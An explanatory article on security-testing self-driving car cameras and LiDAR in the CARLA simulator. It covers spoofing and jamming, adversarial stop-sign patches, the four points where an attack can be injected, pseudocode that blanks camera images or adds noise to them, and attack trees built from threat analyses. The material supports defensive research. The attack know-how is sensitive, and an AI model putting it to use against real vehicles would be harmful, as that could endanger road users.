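# Testing the cybersecurity of self-driving car cameras and LiDAR in simulation

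## How self-driving cars sense the road, and why attacks on them are simulated

Software steers, accelerates and brakes a self-driving car using sensor readings. Most of the information about the street comes from cameras and from LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Both take in light from outside the vehicle, so someone at the roadside can interfere with them without access to the car's computers. Security researchers have demonstrated such interference since 2015. To learn how it affects driving, many of them use simulators, which generate a virtual town, its traffic and the data a car's sensors would record there. They most often use CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving.

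A simulated attack tests whether the car would still drive safely. Corrupted sensor data or a mistake by the object-recognition software is not enough to determine this, because a good deal of other software runs between object recognition and braking.

### What a camera and a LiDAR deliver

A camera produces an image, a grid of pixels that each have a colour and a brightness. The image doesn't record distance, so software has to infer it from apparent size, differences between the views from two lenses, or changes between frames. Cars rely on cameras to read signs and traffic lights because images capture colour and fine detail. A neural network then turns the image into a list of objects. In *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) describe each entry as a box around the object, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score.

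A LiDAR sends out its own light, and computes distance from the time a pulse takes to return:

distance = speed of light × travel time / 2

The division by two accounts for the pulse travelling to the surface and back. An echo after 200 nanoseconds puts the surface about 30 metres away, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts that distance by 15 centimetres. The sensor also records the direction of each pulse, which together with the distance gives a position in space. The positions from one scan make up the point cloud, which has gaps between its points. The ibeo LUX 3, one of two devices that Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues attacked in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015), scans in four layers, and at its fastest setting neighbouring pulses are half a degree apart. They are therefore 17 centimetres apart at a distance of 20 metres and 87 centimetres apart at 100 metres,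 where two neighbouring pulses can pass on either side of a pedestrian. Current sensors scan more densely, but distant objects still return few points.

Attackers can also exploit the way each sensor measures. A camera records whatever light reaches it. A basic LiDAR cannot tell its own reflected pulse from an imitation, so a false pulse that arrives before the real echo makes the measured distance too short, as Deng, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021). Spoofing means making a sensor report something false, such as an object that is not there. Jamming is a cruder attack that drowns the signal in glare or noise. In *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) consider jamming easier to detect because the sensor stops receiving anything useful, whereas a spoofed reading can pass as an ordinary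 one.

### From sensor data to steering

In a modular design, the data pass through a chain of separate programs. Perception finds the objects in the image and the point cloud. Tracking links detections from one frame to the next, so that a cyclist seen in both counts as one cyclist, and it can keep track of an object for a moment when the detector misses it. Prediction estimates where each road user will be in the next few seconds, and planning chooses a path and a speed. Control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands, often with a PID controller, a formula that corrects the car's course using the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Cars with several sensors also need sensor fusion, which combines their data into one estimate of the surroundings. As Khan and colleagues point out, each program treats the output of the one before it as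 correct, so an early mistake can affect how the car steers, accelerates and brakes.

An end-to-end design replaces most of this chain with one neural network, which maps sensor data directly to a path or to driving commands. DAVE-2, an early example cited by Deng and colleagues, takes images from a front camera and outputs a steering angle. In 2022, Shen, Wang and colleagues wrote in *SoK* that industry used such networks only for demonstrations, but Tesla has since replaced its modular code with an end-to-end architecture, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, acknowledged that the old code was much easier to debug.

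Other companies mix the two designs. In *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, says its model improves on both pure designs by keeping separate components but training them together and letting them exchange learned numerical representations. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president with a commercial interest in the claim, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Nvidia runs a classical system and a newer reasoning model side by side, and an arbitration layer picks between the paths they propose, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026).

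A self-driving car's design determines what a security tester can inspect. In a modular car, the tester can check whether a phantom obstacle entered the object list, whether the tracker kept it and whether the planner braked for it. A purely end-to-end car may have no intermediate output to inspect between the camera pixels and the planned path. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) criticizes networks that go straight from vision to action for this reason, and modular designs for letting errors build up from one module to the next.

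The driving software that researchers attack in the CARLA simulator often combines a neural network with ordinary control code. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) catalogued nine open-source driving agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition. A driving agent is software that reads sensor data and outputs steering, throttle and brake commands. All nine use camera images, and three also use LiDAR. In six of them, a neural network predicts waypoints, a series of positions the car should pass through, and ordinary control code turns these into driving commands.

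### Whom the test defends against

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Petit and colleagues assumed an outsider with little money or time who does not know how the sensor works internally and wants to cause an accident, force the car to stop or disrupt traffic. Wong and colleagues assumed an attacker who has a full copy of the neural network that processes the car's camera images and wants the car to halt or leave its lane. This attacker can put up a printed patch in a public place but cannot change it afterwards or interfere with the LiDAR or GPS.

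A car that withstands one of these attackers may well fail against the other. The claim that a driving agent "resisted attack" therefore means little unless we know which attack it faced, who carried it out, and what the attacker knew.

### Fooled detectors and crashed cars

The simplest way to test an attack is to feed altered images or scans to one model and count its mistakes. This test is open-loop because the model's output does not affect the next input. In a closed-loop test, the car's reaction changes what its sensors record next, so only this kind of test can end in a collision. If the car brakes for a phantom obstacle, the following frames show the street from a slower car, and the tracker, planner and controller all work from those frames.

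Testing a detector alone can give a very different result from testing the whole driving system. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested published attacks that put a pattern on a stop sign to make a camera-based detector miss it. They printed the altered signs at full size, filmed them from a car's line of travel at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector still reported the sign at each distance. Then they ran driving software with tracking, planning and control in a simulator and randomly deleted its stop-sign detections at the rates they had measured on the road. The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2 percent against its detector, but none of the five pairings of attack and detector made the simulated car run a stop sign, in ten runs per pairing at each of 25, 30 and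 35 miles per hour.

The explanation is the distance at which the detector fails. At 30 miles per hour the car needed about 15 metres to brake. In one pairing, the attacked detector still detected the sign in 90.4 percent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker had registered it before the car had to start braking. The headline figure of 71.2 percent is also less impressive than it sounds, because it is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five farthest, beyond 20 metres, that detector did not find the unaltered sign either.

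Thirty runs without a violation are still compatible with a true violation rate of nearly 10 percent. Deleting detections at random probably also overstates the car's resistance to attack, because a tracker can bridge scattered gaps more easily than the unbroken series of misses that a real altered sign might produce. The result also applies only to those particular attacks. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attack around the car's braking distance and the rest of the driving system, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points.

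Wong and colleagues found a similar gap with driving agents in CARLA. Some of their patches made the neural network predict a wrong turn, but the agent's PID controller or a GPS-based rule overrode the prediction. Patches designed to stop the car often worked on several agents, while those designed to steer it had to be tailored to each one.

For a long time, researchers rarely studied how attacks affect driving. Only 16 of the 63 entries in Shen and colleagues' survey of attacks and defences examined this at all. For attacks on camera object detection, the most popular subject, the share was 7.4 percent. The survey also cites an estimate that an attack on a camera detector can succeed up to 98 percent of the time and still fail to disturb the tracker that uses the detector's output.

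A closed-loop test should measure survivability, the vehicle's ability to stay safe and, if possible, finish its trip while under attack. The definition includes finishing the trip because an attacker can do harm without causing a collision. Shen and colleagues describe attacks that leave a car stopped in front of a phantom obstacle, or at a light that its software keeps classifying as red, with traffic stuck behind it.

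### From the laboratory bench to the simulator

In 2015, Petit and colleagues attacked a driver-assistance camera and a LiDAR in a laboratory with equipment that cost less than 60 dollars. They overexposed the camera's image until the background disappeared, and they made the LiDAR detect walls that weren't there. The experiments showed that cheap equipment can deceive the sensors, but they involved no driving, so they could not show how a car would respond.

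Testing these attacks on a real road is dangerous because they are meant to cause accidents. It is also expensive. Shen and colleagues put the price of a suitable vehicle at 250,000 dollars, before the cost of a test site and the engineers' time. Precautions against an accident can also limit what a test shows. Li and colleagues observe that safety measures often restrict real-vehicle experiments to the sensing software, and a team that puts a human at the wheel no longer learns whether the car would have crashed. Road tests are also hard to repeat because the traffic is never the same twice. In a simulator, a tester can run the same street, weather and traffic with and without the attack and compare the results. The run without the attack, called the golden run, is the baseline for judging the others.

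Simulated sensor data differ from real sensor data, which Li and colleagues count among the main weaknesses of the method.

The techniques came partly from reliability engineering, where fault injection, the practice of breaking something on purpose to see whether the rest of the system copes, is decades old. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *AVFI*, first presented at a workshop in 2018, brought it to self-driving cars in CARLA. Their tool intercepts a camera image on its way from the simulator to the driving agent, alters it and passes it on. It can also corrupt LiDAR and GPS readings, flip bits in the hardware, add noise to the neural network's parameters or delay its commands. To score the damage they used four measures:

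- mission success rate, the percentage of trips that the car completes within a fixed time
- traffic violations per kilometre
- accidents per kilometre
- the time between the fault and the first traffic violation

In preliminary results, violations per kilometre rose significantly when the tool delayed the network's commands by 30 frames, or two seconds, without using any false images.

Attacks differ from faults because an attacker chooses when to strike, whereas faults occur at random. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), by the same group, shows how much this matters. A tool that searched for harmful combinations of fault and traffic situation found 561 safety-critical faults in under four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none.

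Dos Santos and Schoop introduced deliberate camera attacks to simulation in *Towards a Simulation-based Framework for the Security Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They extended an open-source driving simulator by adding attacks to the virtual scene as computer graphics effects. They also wrote a formal model in CSP, a mathematical notation for interacting processes, from which a tester could derive every combination of sensor and attack. They too called their results preliminary, but researchers still combine effects that imitate attacks with a systematic way of choosing which attacks to run.

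*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers, 59 of them at research institutes, about how they test self-driving cars. Eighty worked on modular systems and 20 on end-to-end ones. CARLA was the most popular simulator. In the survey, 52.73 percent of industry practitioners focused on real-world testing, while 62.30 percent of academic researchers used simulation. Liao and colleagues suggest cost and safety as the likely reasons.

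Those two percentages cannot be shares of the 59 institute respondents and the remaining 41, because no whole number of people produces them. They do fit 29 out of 55 and 38 out of 61, so possibly 55 respondents test on the road, 29 of them from industry, and 61 test in simulation, 38 of them from academia. If so, industry and academia differ rather less than the published wording suggests. The sample is also not random, since Liao and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and through 5,200 emails to contributors on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

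Only 27 percent of respondents said they test sensors, the part of the car that jamming and spoofing affect first. About 85 percent of those who answered that part of the survey, which would match 23 of the 27 people who test sensors, defend against such attacks with sensor fusion and anomaly detection. Academics made up 84 percent of those who raised concerns about attacks in the follow-up answers.

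## How CARLA runs a test and where an attack can enter it

CARLA splits the work between a server and its clients. The server holds the virtual town, moves the vehicles and pedestrians, computes the physics and produces the sensor data. A client is a Python or C++ script that requests data from the server or changes to the world. The driving agent and the tester's script both run on the client side. The tester's script puts the car on its route and switches the attack on and off.

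CARLA also includes a Traffic Manager, which drives the other vehicles, and a recorder, which replays a finished run. Testers can use the recorder to look at a crash again with different sensors. But a replayed car repeats its recorded movements whatever its sensors show, so testers cannot use a replay to find out whether a new attack would have caused a crash.

### One step of the simulation

Simulated time advances in steps, and the tester chooses their length. At 0.05 seconds, the value in CARLA's example scripts, 20 steps make one simulated second. A step runs as follows:

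1. The client sends a "tick", a message that tells the server to go ahead.
2. The server advances the world by 0.05 seconds. It computes the physics in slices of at most 0.01 seconds, because speeds and accelerations become inaccurate with longer ones.
3. The server renders the camera image, computes the point cloud and labels both with the number of the frame.
4. The driving agent reads the data and answers with values for steering, throttle and brake.
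5. The client passes these values to the car, and they take effect in the next step.

At 30 miles per hour the car covers 67 centimetres in one step. The next image shows the street from the position the last command moved the car to, so the test is closed-loop. Since CARLA's *release 0.9.4* (2019), the server has carried out the events within a step in a strict order. Only one client should send ticks, because the server runs one step for every tick it receives. An attack script that runs as a separate client must therefore not send any.

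### Why the simulator has to wait for the driving agent

CARLA's default settings are a poor choice for attack tests. By default, the server runs as fast as it can without waiting for the client, and the length of each step depends on how long the server took to compute it. If the agent's neural network needs 0.3 seconds per image, a car at 30 miles per hour travels four metres before the brake command arrives. It would travel less far on a faster computer, so a collision may result from the tester's slow graphics card rather than the attack.

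According to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, a slow client can also lose data or mix them up, and a tester using several sensors cannot know whether their readings come from the same moment. Camera images usually arrive a couple of frames late. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 1.3 metres in two frames, so sensor fusion could place the camera and LiDAR detections of the same pedestrian more than a metre apart, even without an attack.

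Synchronous mode solves this by making the server wait for each tick. It also needs a fixed time step. With a variable one, the step includes the time the server spent waiting, and the physics stops working properly once a step exceeds 0.1 seconds.

In synchronous mode, the simulation pauses while the agent computes, so an agent that needs 0.3 seconds brakes at the same spot as one that needs 0.03. A real car keeps moving during that time, and Jha and colleagues found that delayed commands alone can raise the number of traffic violations. To include computing time in the test, the tester has to delay each command by the matching number of simulation steps. Otherwise, an attack that slows the software down, for example by flooding it with false objects, may look harmless.

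Repeating a run also requires reusing the same random seeds, the numbers that determine each sequence of pseudo-random values. The Traffic Manager has one seed, the simulated GPS and motion sensors have their own, and CARLA's source code contains another for the LiDAR's noise and missing points. The attack should also have its own random number generator. If it shared one with the traffic, switching the attack on would change how the other cars drive, and the attacked run would differ from the golden run in more than the attack.

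CARLA's developers promise the same outcome every time if the tester also switches on synchronous mode before loading the town, reloads the town for every repetition, and sends commands in batches. Batching is needed because a busy server occasionally loses single commands. The promise doesn't cover the driving agent, which may have randomness of its own, so testers still repeat each test case. The Traffic Manager had no fully deterministic mode until version 0.9.11, released in December 2020 (CARLA, 2020). Wong and colleagues ran their patch attacks on version 0.9.10, which lacked this mode.

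### How CARLA produces a camera image

The camera image comes from Unreal Engine, software for making video games. The engine draws the scene from the camera's position, by default at 800 by 600 pixels with a 90-degree field of view. It then applies effects "for the sake of realism", which CARLA's *Sensors reference* lists for the 0.9 series:

- darker borders
- grain
- bloom, a glow around intense lights
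- lens flares
- blur for objects that are out of focus
- automatic exposure, which imitates the way an eye adapts to bright and dark surroundings

The tester can adjust lens distortion, motion blur, shutter speed and light sensitivity, or turn the effects off. Two studies that used "the CARLA camera" may therefore have used rather different camera settings.

The effects imitate the look of a photograph without simulating how an image sensor works. Many real cameras, for instance, have a rolling shutter, which reads out an image row by row, so a flickering light leaves stripes. The settings cover neither this nor how a pixel behaves when a strong light overloads it. A tester who points a bright light at the simulated camera gets bloom, flare and an exposure adjustment, all based on values that someone chose to make the picture look right.

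Newer versions of CARLA can bypass the game engine's renderer. CARLA (2025) added support for NuRec, an NVIDIA system that renders scenes from a learned representation of light and geometry. A later section covers measurements of how closely any of these images match real ones.

### How CARLA produces a point cloud

CARLA's standard LiDAR doesn't simulate light pulses. For each laser it draws a straight line into the scene, finds the first surface that the line hits and records the position of that point. The tester sets the number of lasers, their range, the vertical angles they cover, how fast the sensor rotates and how many points it produces per second. The number of points that each laser delivers in one step is

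points per laser and step = points per second / (steps per second × number of lasers)

CARLA's default LiDAR is very weak. It has 32 lasers and produces 56,000 points per second at ten rotations per second, which gives each laser 175 points per turn, or one every two degrees. At ten metres, neighbouring points are 36 centimetres apart. The default range is also ten metres, which is less than the braking distance of Wang and colleagues' car at 30 miles per hour. At that speed, a car with the default LiDAR would hit a stationary obstacle even without an attack, unless its camera detected the obstacle earlier.

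Four kinds of parameter make the scan less perfect:

| Parameter | Effect | Default |
|---|---|---|
| General drop-off | removes a random share of all points | 45 percent |
| Attenuation | lowers the intensity of a point with distance | 0.004 per metre |
| Intensity drop-off | removes faint points with a probability that rises as intensity falls | none above an intensity of 0.8, 40 percent at zero |
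| Distance noise | moves each point randomly along its laser line | off |

The intensity follows from distance alone:

intensity = e^(−a × d)

where a is the attenuation rate and d the distance in metres. With the default rate, intensity falls to 0.8 at about 56 metres, so nearer points never disappear for being faint. At 100 metres the intensity is 0.67, and the sensor removes a further 6.5 percent of the points that survived the general drop-off. Far more of the default loss is therefore a uniform thinning that affects a nearby wall as much as a distant cyclist.

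CARLA's formula for LiDAR intensity ignores the surface a beam hits, so a black car, a white van and a mirror at the same distance return the same intensity. The simulated beam also stops at the mirror, where real light would bounce onward. CARLA treats each beam as a line with no width, but a real beam spreads, so it can hit both the edge of a car and the wall behind it and produce two echoes. TIER IV, a Tokyo company that develops driving software, offers a LiDAR model with spreading beams and several returns per pulse. NVIDIA describes a model that sends out secondary rays according to the material of each surface, so light can bounce more than once.

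The simulated point cloud also lacks the distortion that motion causes. All the points from one step show the world at a single moment, whereas a real sensor that turns ten times a second takes a tenth of a second to complete a scan. A car at 30 miles per hour moves 1.3 metres in that time.

For security tests, the most serious omission in CARLA's standard LiDAR is the laser pulse. The model has no receiver and doesn't time returning pulses, so a tester can't simulate a spoofing attack by sending it a false pulse. Instead, the tester has to decide which false points the attack would create and write them into the point cloud.

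### Four places to insert an attack

A tester can change the scene, the sensor model, the data on its way to the driving agent, or the driving software. Each injection point corresponds to a different attacker.

| Injection point | What the tester changes | Access a real attacker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | an object, surface or light in the virtual town | a public place on the car's route |
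| Sensor model | the way the camera or LiDAR converts the scene into data | a line of sight to the sensor, or a chance to tamper with it |
| Data stream | finished images or point clouds | the car's internal network or wiring |
| Driving software | detected objects, network parameters or commands | the car's computer, or the supply chain of its software |

Wong and colleagues inserted their patches into the simulated scene. CARLA can replace an object's surface texture while the simulation runs, so they did not have to alter the driving agent or its scenarios. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) used a more laborious method, editing the image on CARLA's stop sign and building a separate copy of the simulator for each altered sign. Their car, driving at 85 kilometres per hour, stopped about four metres before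 the normal sign and about ten metres past the altered one.

An attack in the scene passes through every later stage, including the rendering, the camera effects and all the driving software. This makes it the most complete of the four tests, but only for attacks that the simulator can render. Wong and colleagues found that CARLA's daylight bleached the colours of their patches, so they varied colour and sharpness during design to compensate. This adapts a patch to Unreal Engine's sunlight, but the test cannot show how the same patch would look in print on a wet road. The test shows even less for LiDAR, because a mirror or a dark coating doesn't change the intensity that CARLA calculates.

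**The sensor model.** To imitate interference with a LiDAR, a tester might raise the general drop-off from 45 to 90 percent, so that the driving agent receives 10 percent of the points instead of the usual 55 percent. Stronger bloom or blur can imitate interference with a camera. The tester has to choose these values before adding the sensor to the simulated world. The simplest way to start an attack partway through a trip is therefore to mount a normal sensor and a disturbed one in the same place and have the client switch between them.

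Such a test shows how much disturbance the driving agent tolerates, but not whether any real device would cause that disturbance, because a drop-off rate of 90 percent does not correspond to a lamp of known power at a known distance. The drop-off also affects every direction equally, while a roadside attacker would probably disturb only part of the view.

**The data stream.** Here the simulator produces a correct image or point cloud, and the tester alters it before the driving agent receives it. Jha and colleagues built their fault injection tool AVFI this way. The pseudocode below blanks a camera image or adds random noise to it for a set period:

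```
attack_random = new_generator(seed = attack_seed)

repeat until the run ends:
    frame_number = world.tick()            # advance by 0.05 s
    image = camera.get(frame_number)       # wait for this step's image
    cloud = lidar.get(frame_number)

    if attack_start <= simulated_time < attack_end:
        if mode == "blank":
            set every pixel of image to 0
        if mode == "noise":
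            add attack_random.normal(0, strength) to every pixel
            limit every pixel to the range 0 to 255

    save(frame_number, mode, strength, image)
    command = driving_agent(image, cloud)
    car.apply(command)                     # takes effect in the next step
```

The same script produces the golden run when the mode is set to "none". Requesting a particular frame number ensures that the image and the point cloud show the same moment. The script leaves the point cloud intact, so a driving agent that fuses both sensors still has one good source during an attack, and the run shows whether the agent uses it.

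Researchers like this injection point because it is easy to program and works with any driving agent, but it is also easy to misinterpret. The script literally models an intruder inside the car's network, yet many researchers use it to represent someone shining a light from the roadside. They then rely on perfect manipulation, the assumption that the attacker changes the sensor data exactly as intended in every frame. The test cannot show whether light could produce those pixels, or whether an attacker could keep the light aimed at a moving car. The blank image is idealised too. It arrives on time and with the correct frame number, while a real failed camera may send nothing or repeat an old image. Software that checks for missing data would notice when the camera sends nothing, but not when it repeats an image.

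**The driving software.** A tester can also skip the sensors and create the error in the driving software. Wang and colleagues did this by deleting stop-sign detections. *PCLA* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, 2025) summarises a study in which Piazzesi and colleagues altered the parameters of a trained network as well as its input images. The simulated cars in that study ignored traffic lights, left the road and collided with their surroundings.

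Editing the object list is the quickest way to learn whether the planner copes with a missing pedestrian, whatever the cause. It cannot show that anyone outside the car could cause the error. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this limitation with their road measurements. Without such a link to physical evidence, a crash produced by editing the list is evidence about the planner but provides little evidence about the danger from an attacker at the roadside.

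### Finding a driving agent to attack

CARLA's autopilot is useless for these tests. It steers using the simulator's own data about the road and traffic, so false images can't affect it. Researchers need an agent that drives using sensor data, and many take one from the CARLA Leaderboard.

The Leaderboard's software sets the competition rules. It puts the car at the start of a route, mounts the sensors the agent asks for, adds traffic, keeps time, and records lane violations, route departures and the share of the route completed. All agents use the same interface, so an attack written for one can run against another. A companion program, ScenarioRunner, stages events along the route, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and checks how the car handles them.

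The same rules hinder security research. According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, users of the Leaderboard code can set the number of other vehicles and pedestrians but not where they start or go. An attack test often needs that control, for example to have a pedestrian cross at the moment the camera goes blank. The agents also cannot run without the Leaderboard code.

PCLA, short for Pretrained CARLA Leaderboard Agents, removes this obstacle. The user supplies a vehicle, a route and the name of an agent. PCLA mounts the sensors the agent requires, converts the route into the format the agent requires and returns the agent's next command on request. The user then applies the command to the car, and can log, delay or alter it first. Switching agents requires changing only one name in the script.

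PCLA's nine agents come from only three research projects, with four from one, four from another and one from a third. An attack that defeats all nine has therefore defeated only three designs. The nine open-source agents in the catalogue by Wong and colleagues are more varied, with one entry for each design. There is now less public evidence of how well such agents drive because, as Wong and colleagues note, the Leaderboard's earlier results disappeared when it moved to a new website in 2025.

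### Connecting a complete driving system

Leaderboard agents are research prototypes. To test software closer to what a real vehicle runs, researchers can connect CARLA to Autoware, an open-source modular driving system. Autoware's programs exchange messages through ROS 2, the second version of a widely used set of software libraries called the Robot Operating System. One program publishes its data under a named topic, and any other program can subscribe to that topic.

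CARLA originally needed the ROS bridge to turn its data into ROS messages and the replies into driving commands. Romano Martinez and colleagues used the bridge for their stop-sign tests. Autoware has its own interface, which advances CARLA in fixed steps, publishes the sensor data at set rates and converts Autoware's commands for the simulated car. Newer versions of CARLA communicate through ROS 2 without a bridge.

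Topics suit data-stream injection well because neither the simulator nor the driving software needs to be changed. The tester has CARLA publish the camera image under a name that Autoware does not use, and a small program reads the image, alters it and republishes it under the name that Autoware expects.

Camera frames can overflow the receiving program's network buffer, and whole frames are then lost without a warning from either side. A frame of 800 by 600 pixels takes up about two megabytes, while the buffer on Linux holds about 200 kilobytes by default. CARLA's *ROS 2 native interface* describes a check in which data from a camera and a LiDAR set to ten frames per second arrived at about two per second, and a larger buffer restored the full rate. A car that receives a fifth of its images may well drive badly, and a tester who overlooks the loss could blame the attack. The tester can detect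 the loss in the golden run only by counting its frames.

### Which version of CARLA the studies use

The current version is CARLA 1.0, which runs on Unreal Engine 5.8, according to CARLA's documentation. It connects to Autoware and to Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model from NVIDIA. TIER IV (2026) announced in November that it had contributed to the built-in Autoware support. The developers have also written 79 procedures that an AI coding assistant can follow to install the simulator, add sensors and traffic, and write and run scenarios. These should make tests much easier to set up.

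CARLA's *release 0.10.0* (2024) replaced the simulator's graphics engine, Unreal Engine 4.26, with version 5.5. Its other changes include a new lighting system, a different physics engine, and potholes and speed bumps in the one town that the developers remodelled. The developers also continued the older line in parallel and published version 0.9.16 for it in September 2025.

Security researchers have stayed with the older engine, Unreal Engine 4. Wong and colleagues (2025) ran their experiments on version 0.9.10, released in September 2020, because the Leaderboard agents they attacked belong to that version. Romano Martinez and colleagues also worked with Unreal Engine 4. PCLA brought Leaderboard agents to version 0.9.15, then the newest, which uses the same engine. In their review of around 100 CARLA studies on reinforcement learning (training software by trial and error), Delavari, Khanzada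 and Kwon (2025) also describe CARLA as built on Unreal Engine 4. The example in *CARLA simulator*, a tutorial for the Autoware driving system, still starts the Unreal Engine 4 server.

Results from one version of CARLA may not hold in another. New lighting changes the colours that reach the camera, so a patch that fooled an agent in version 0.9.10 could fail in 1.0, or an agent trained on the old images could drive worse in the new town even without a patch. New physics can change the braking distance, which often affects the outcome of an attack. A tester who moves to a newer version has to repeat the golden runs in it before comparing results with earlier work.

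## Turning a list of threats into runnable test cases

Before testers can run an attack in CARLA, they must decide which attacks matter and describe each one precisely enough for a script to execute. Carmakers begin with a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which lists the ways someone could interfere with a vehicle and rates how serious and how likely each one is. A typical entry might read "an attacker makes the LiDAR report an obstacle that is not there". A simulator can't run this entry because it doesn't specify the street, the car's speed, the size of the obstacle, how long the obstacle appears or what would count as a failure.

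### From a threat to an attack tree

The analysis starts from an asset, meaning something worth protecting. For the false obstacle, the asset is the correctness of the point cloud. The damage scenario describes the harm. Here, the car brakes sharply on a clear road and is hit from behind, or it stops and blocks the lane. The threat scenario describes the cause, which is a person at the roadside making the LiDAR report points where there is no object.

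The analyst then rates the risk. Marksteiner, Marko and colleagues (2021), in *A Process to Facilitate Automated Automotive Cybersecurity Testing*, use a common formula:

risk = impact × probability of occurrence

On an invented scale from 1 to 3, a rear-end collision might score 3 for impact. The attack might score 2 for probability, since it takes special equipment but no access to the car. Multiplying the scores gives a risk of 6, which requires a countermeasure if the company accepts risks only up to 4. The company then sets a security goal, for example that a false LiDAR object must not make the car brake dangerously, and derives software requirements from it. The probability score is the least certain because analysts rarely have incident statistics for sensor attacks. Instead, they estimate how much expertise, equipment and time an attacker would need.

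An attack tree shows the different ways of carrying out the threat. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the steps that lead to it branch out below:

```
The car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist
|
+-- The point cloud contains a false object
|   +-- someone at the roadside sends false light pulses
|   +-- someone puts a reflecting surface beside the road
|   +-- an intruder in the car's network adds points
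|
+-- The object list contains a false object
    +-- an intruder changes the driving software
```

Any one of the four lowest branches can be enough, as long as the tracker keeps the object and the planner brakes for it. *From TARA to Test*, by Marksteiner, Schmittner and colleagues, connects such steps through preconditions, which must hold before a step can happen, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. One step's postcondition can be the next step's precondition.

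This helps the tester choose an injection point. Three of the branches end in the same postcondition, false points in the point cloud, so writing those points into the data stream tests the rest of the path for all three.

### A complete test-case record

The 2021 process by Marksteiner and colleagues distinguishes between a test scenario, which describes what to do in terms that fit many cars, and a test case, which adds the details of one system. They list what a test case may contain, including its purpose, the system configuration, the input data, the pass and fail criteria and a link back to the threat. The record below fills in such a list for the false obstacle, using invented values.

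| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether a false LiDAR obstacle makes the car brake dangerously |
| Threat and requirement | Threat 7, roadside spoofing of the LiDAR; requirement 7, no hard braking for an object that does not exist |
| Threat model | An outsider who wants the car to brake, has a line of sight to the LiDAR and does not know the driving software |
| System under test | Autoware with a front camera and a roof LiDAR; software version and settings file stored with the record |
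| LiDAR settings | 64 lasers, 100-metre range, 1.28 million points per second, 20 rotations per second |
| Simulator | CARLA 0.9.15, synchronous mode, steps of 0.05 seconds |
| Scene | Town06, clear noon, dry road, one car following 20 metres behind |
| Route | Route 3: 400 metres straight ahead at 30 miles per hour |
| Attack | False points in the shape of the back of a car, standing still in the lane |
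| Injection point | Data stream, between the LiDAR and the driving software |
| Strength | 60 false points per scan |
| Position | 30 metres ahead of the car at the start of the attack, then fixed to the road |
| Timing | Starts after 10 seconds and lasts 1 second (20 steps) |
| Precondition | The car is travelling at 28 to 32 miles per hour when the attack starts |
| Pass criterion | No collision, deceleration always below 3 m/s², arrival within 10 seconds of the golden run |
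| End of run | End of the route, a collision or 120 simulated seconds |
| Random seeds | Traffic 101, LiDAR 102, GPS and motion sensors 103, attack 104 |
| Repeat | 1 of 30, each with its own seeds |

The precondition adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to pass and fail. A run is inconclusive if the car is standing still after ten seconds, because a false obstacle can't make a stationary car brake. Counting that run as a pass would make the driving software look safer than it is. A run is also inconclusive if the golden run breaks the pass criterion.

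The attack script also needs testing. Marksteiner and colleagues recommend trying a new script on one configuration where the attack should succeed and one where it should fail. For the false obstacle, the first could be a simple program that brakes for any cluster of LiDAR points in its lane, and the second a program that ignores the LiDAR. If neither brakes, the false points are probably not reaching the software.

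We learn little from one record about how well the car resists attack. At 30 miles per hour, the car covers about 13 metres during the one-second attack, so the false obstacle vanishes when the car is still 17 metres away. The car in Wang and colleagues' stop-sign study needed about 15 metres to brake. Software that brakes as late as possible would therefore pass this test but could fail if the obstacle stayed for two seconds.

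### Deriving cases from the attacker's path

Writing such records by hand is slow. *From TARA to Test*, presented in December 2023, describes how to generate them from the attack tree. Marksteiner and colleagues treat each point in the tree as a state, such as "has access to the entertainment system", and label each connection between two states with the action that leads from one to the other. The actions come from a small formal language for describing attacks. Following a path through the tree and collecting the labels produces a test scenario, and a database then supplies the details of the particular car. In *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software* (2025), Roberts presents a similar language, ADSecLang, designed specifically for driving software.

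In their case study, Marksteiner and colleagues modelled a car with an added Android entertainment system, and their analysis tool found 103 threats. The researchers followed one path from a wireless connection through the entertainment system to the dashboard, where an attacker could falsify the speed display, and ran the resulting test on their test system.

A tree can contain far more paths than anyone can test. *A Model-Driven Methodology for Automotive Cybersecurity Test Case Generation* (Marksteiner and Priller, 2021) assigns each path a "cost of attack", an estimate of how difficult it is for the attacker. The tester sets a minimum security value, tries every path below it, starting with the lowest, and passes the car if none of the attacks works. In the paper's example, the tester doesn't know the car's exact design and has three candidate models of it. The lowest values in the three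 models are 23, 30 and 28, so with a minimum of 30, the first and third models need better protection.

The rule is clear, but its result depends on people's cost estimates and choice of threshold. If an analyst wrongly rates an attack as too expensive, it never gets tested.

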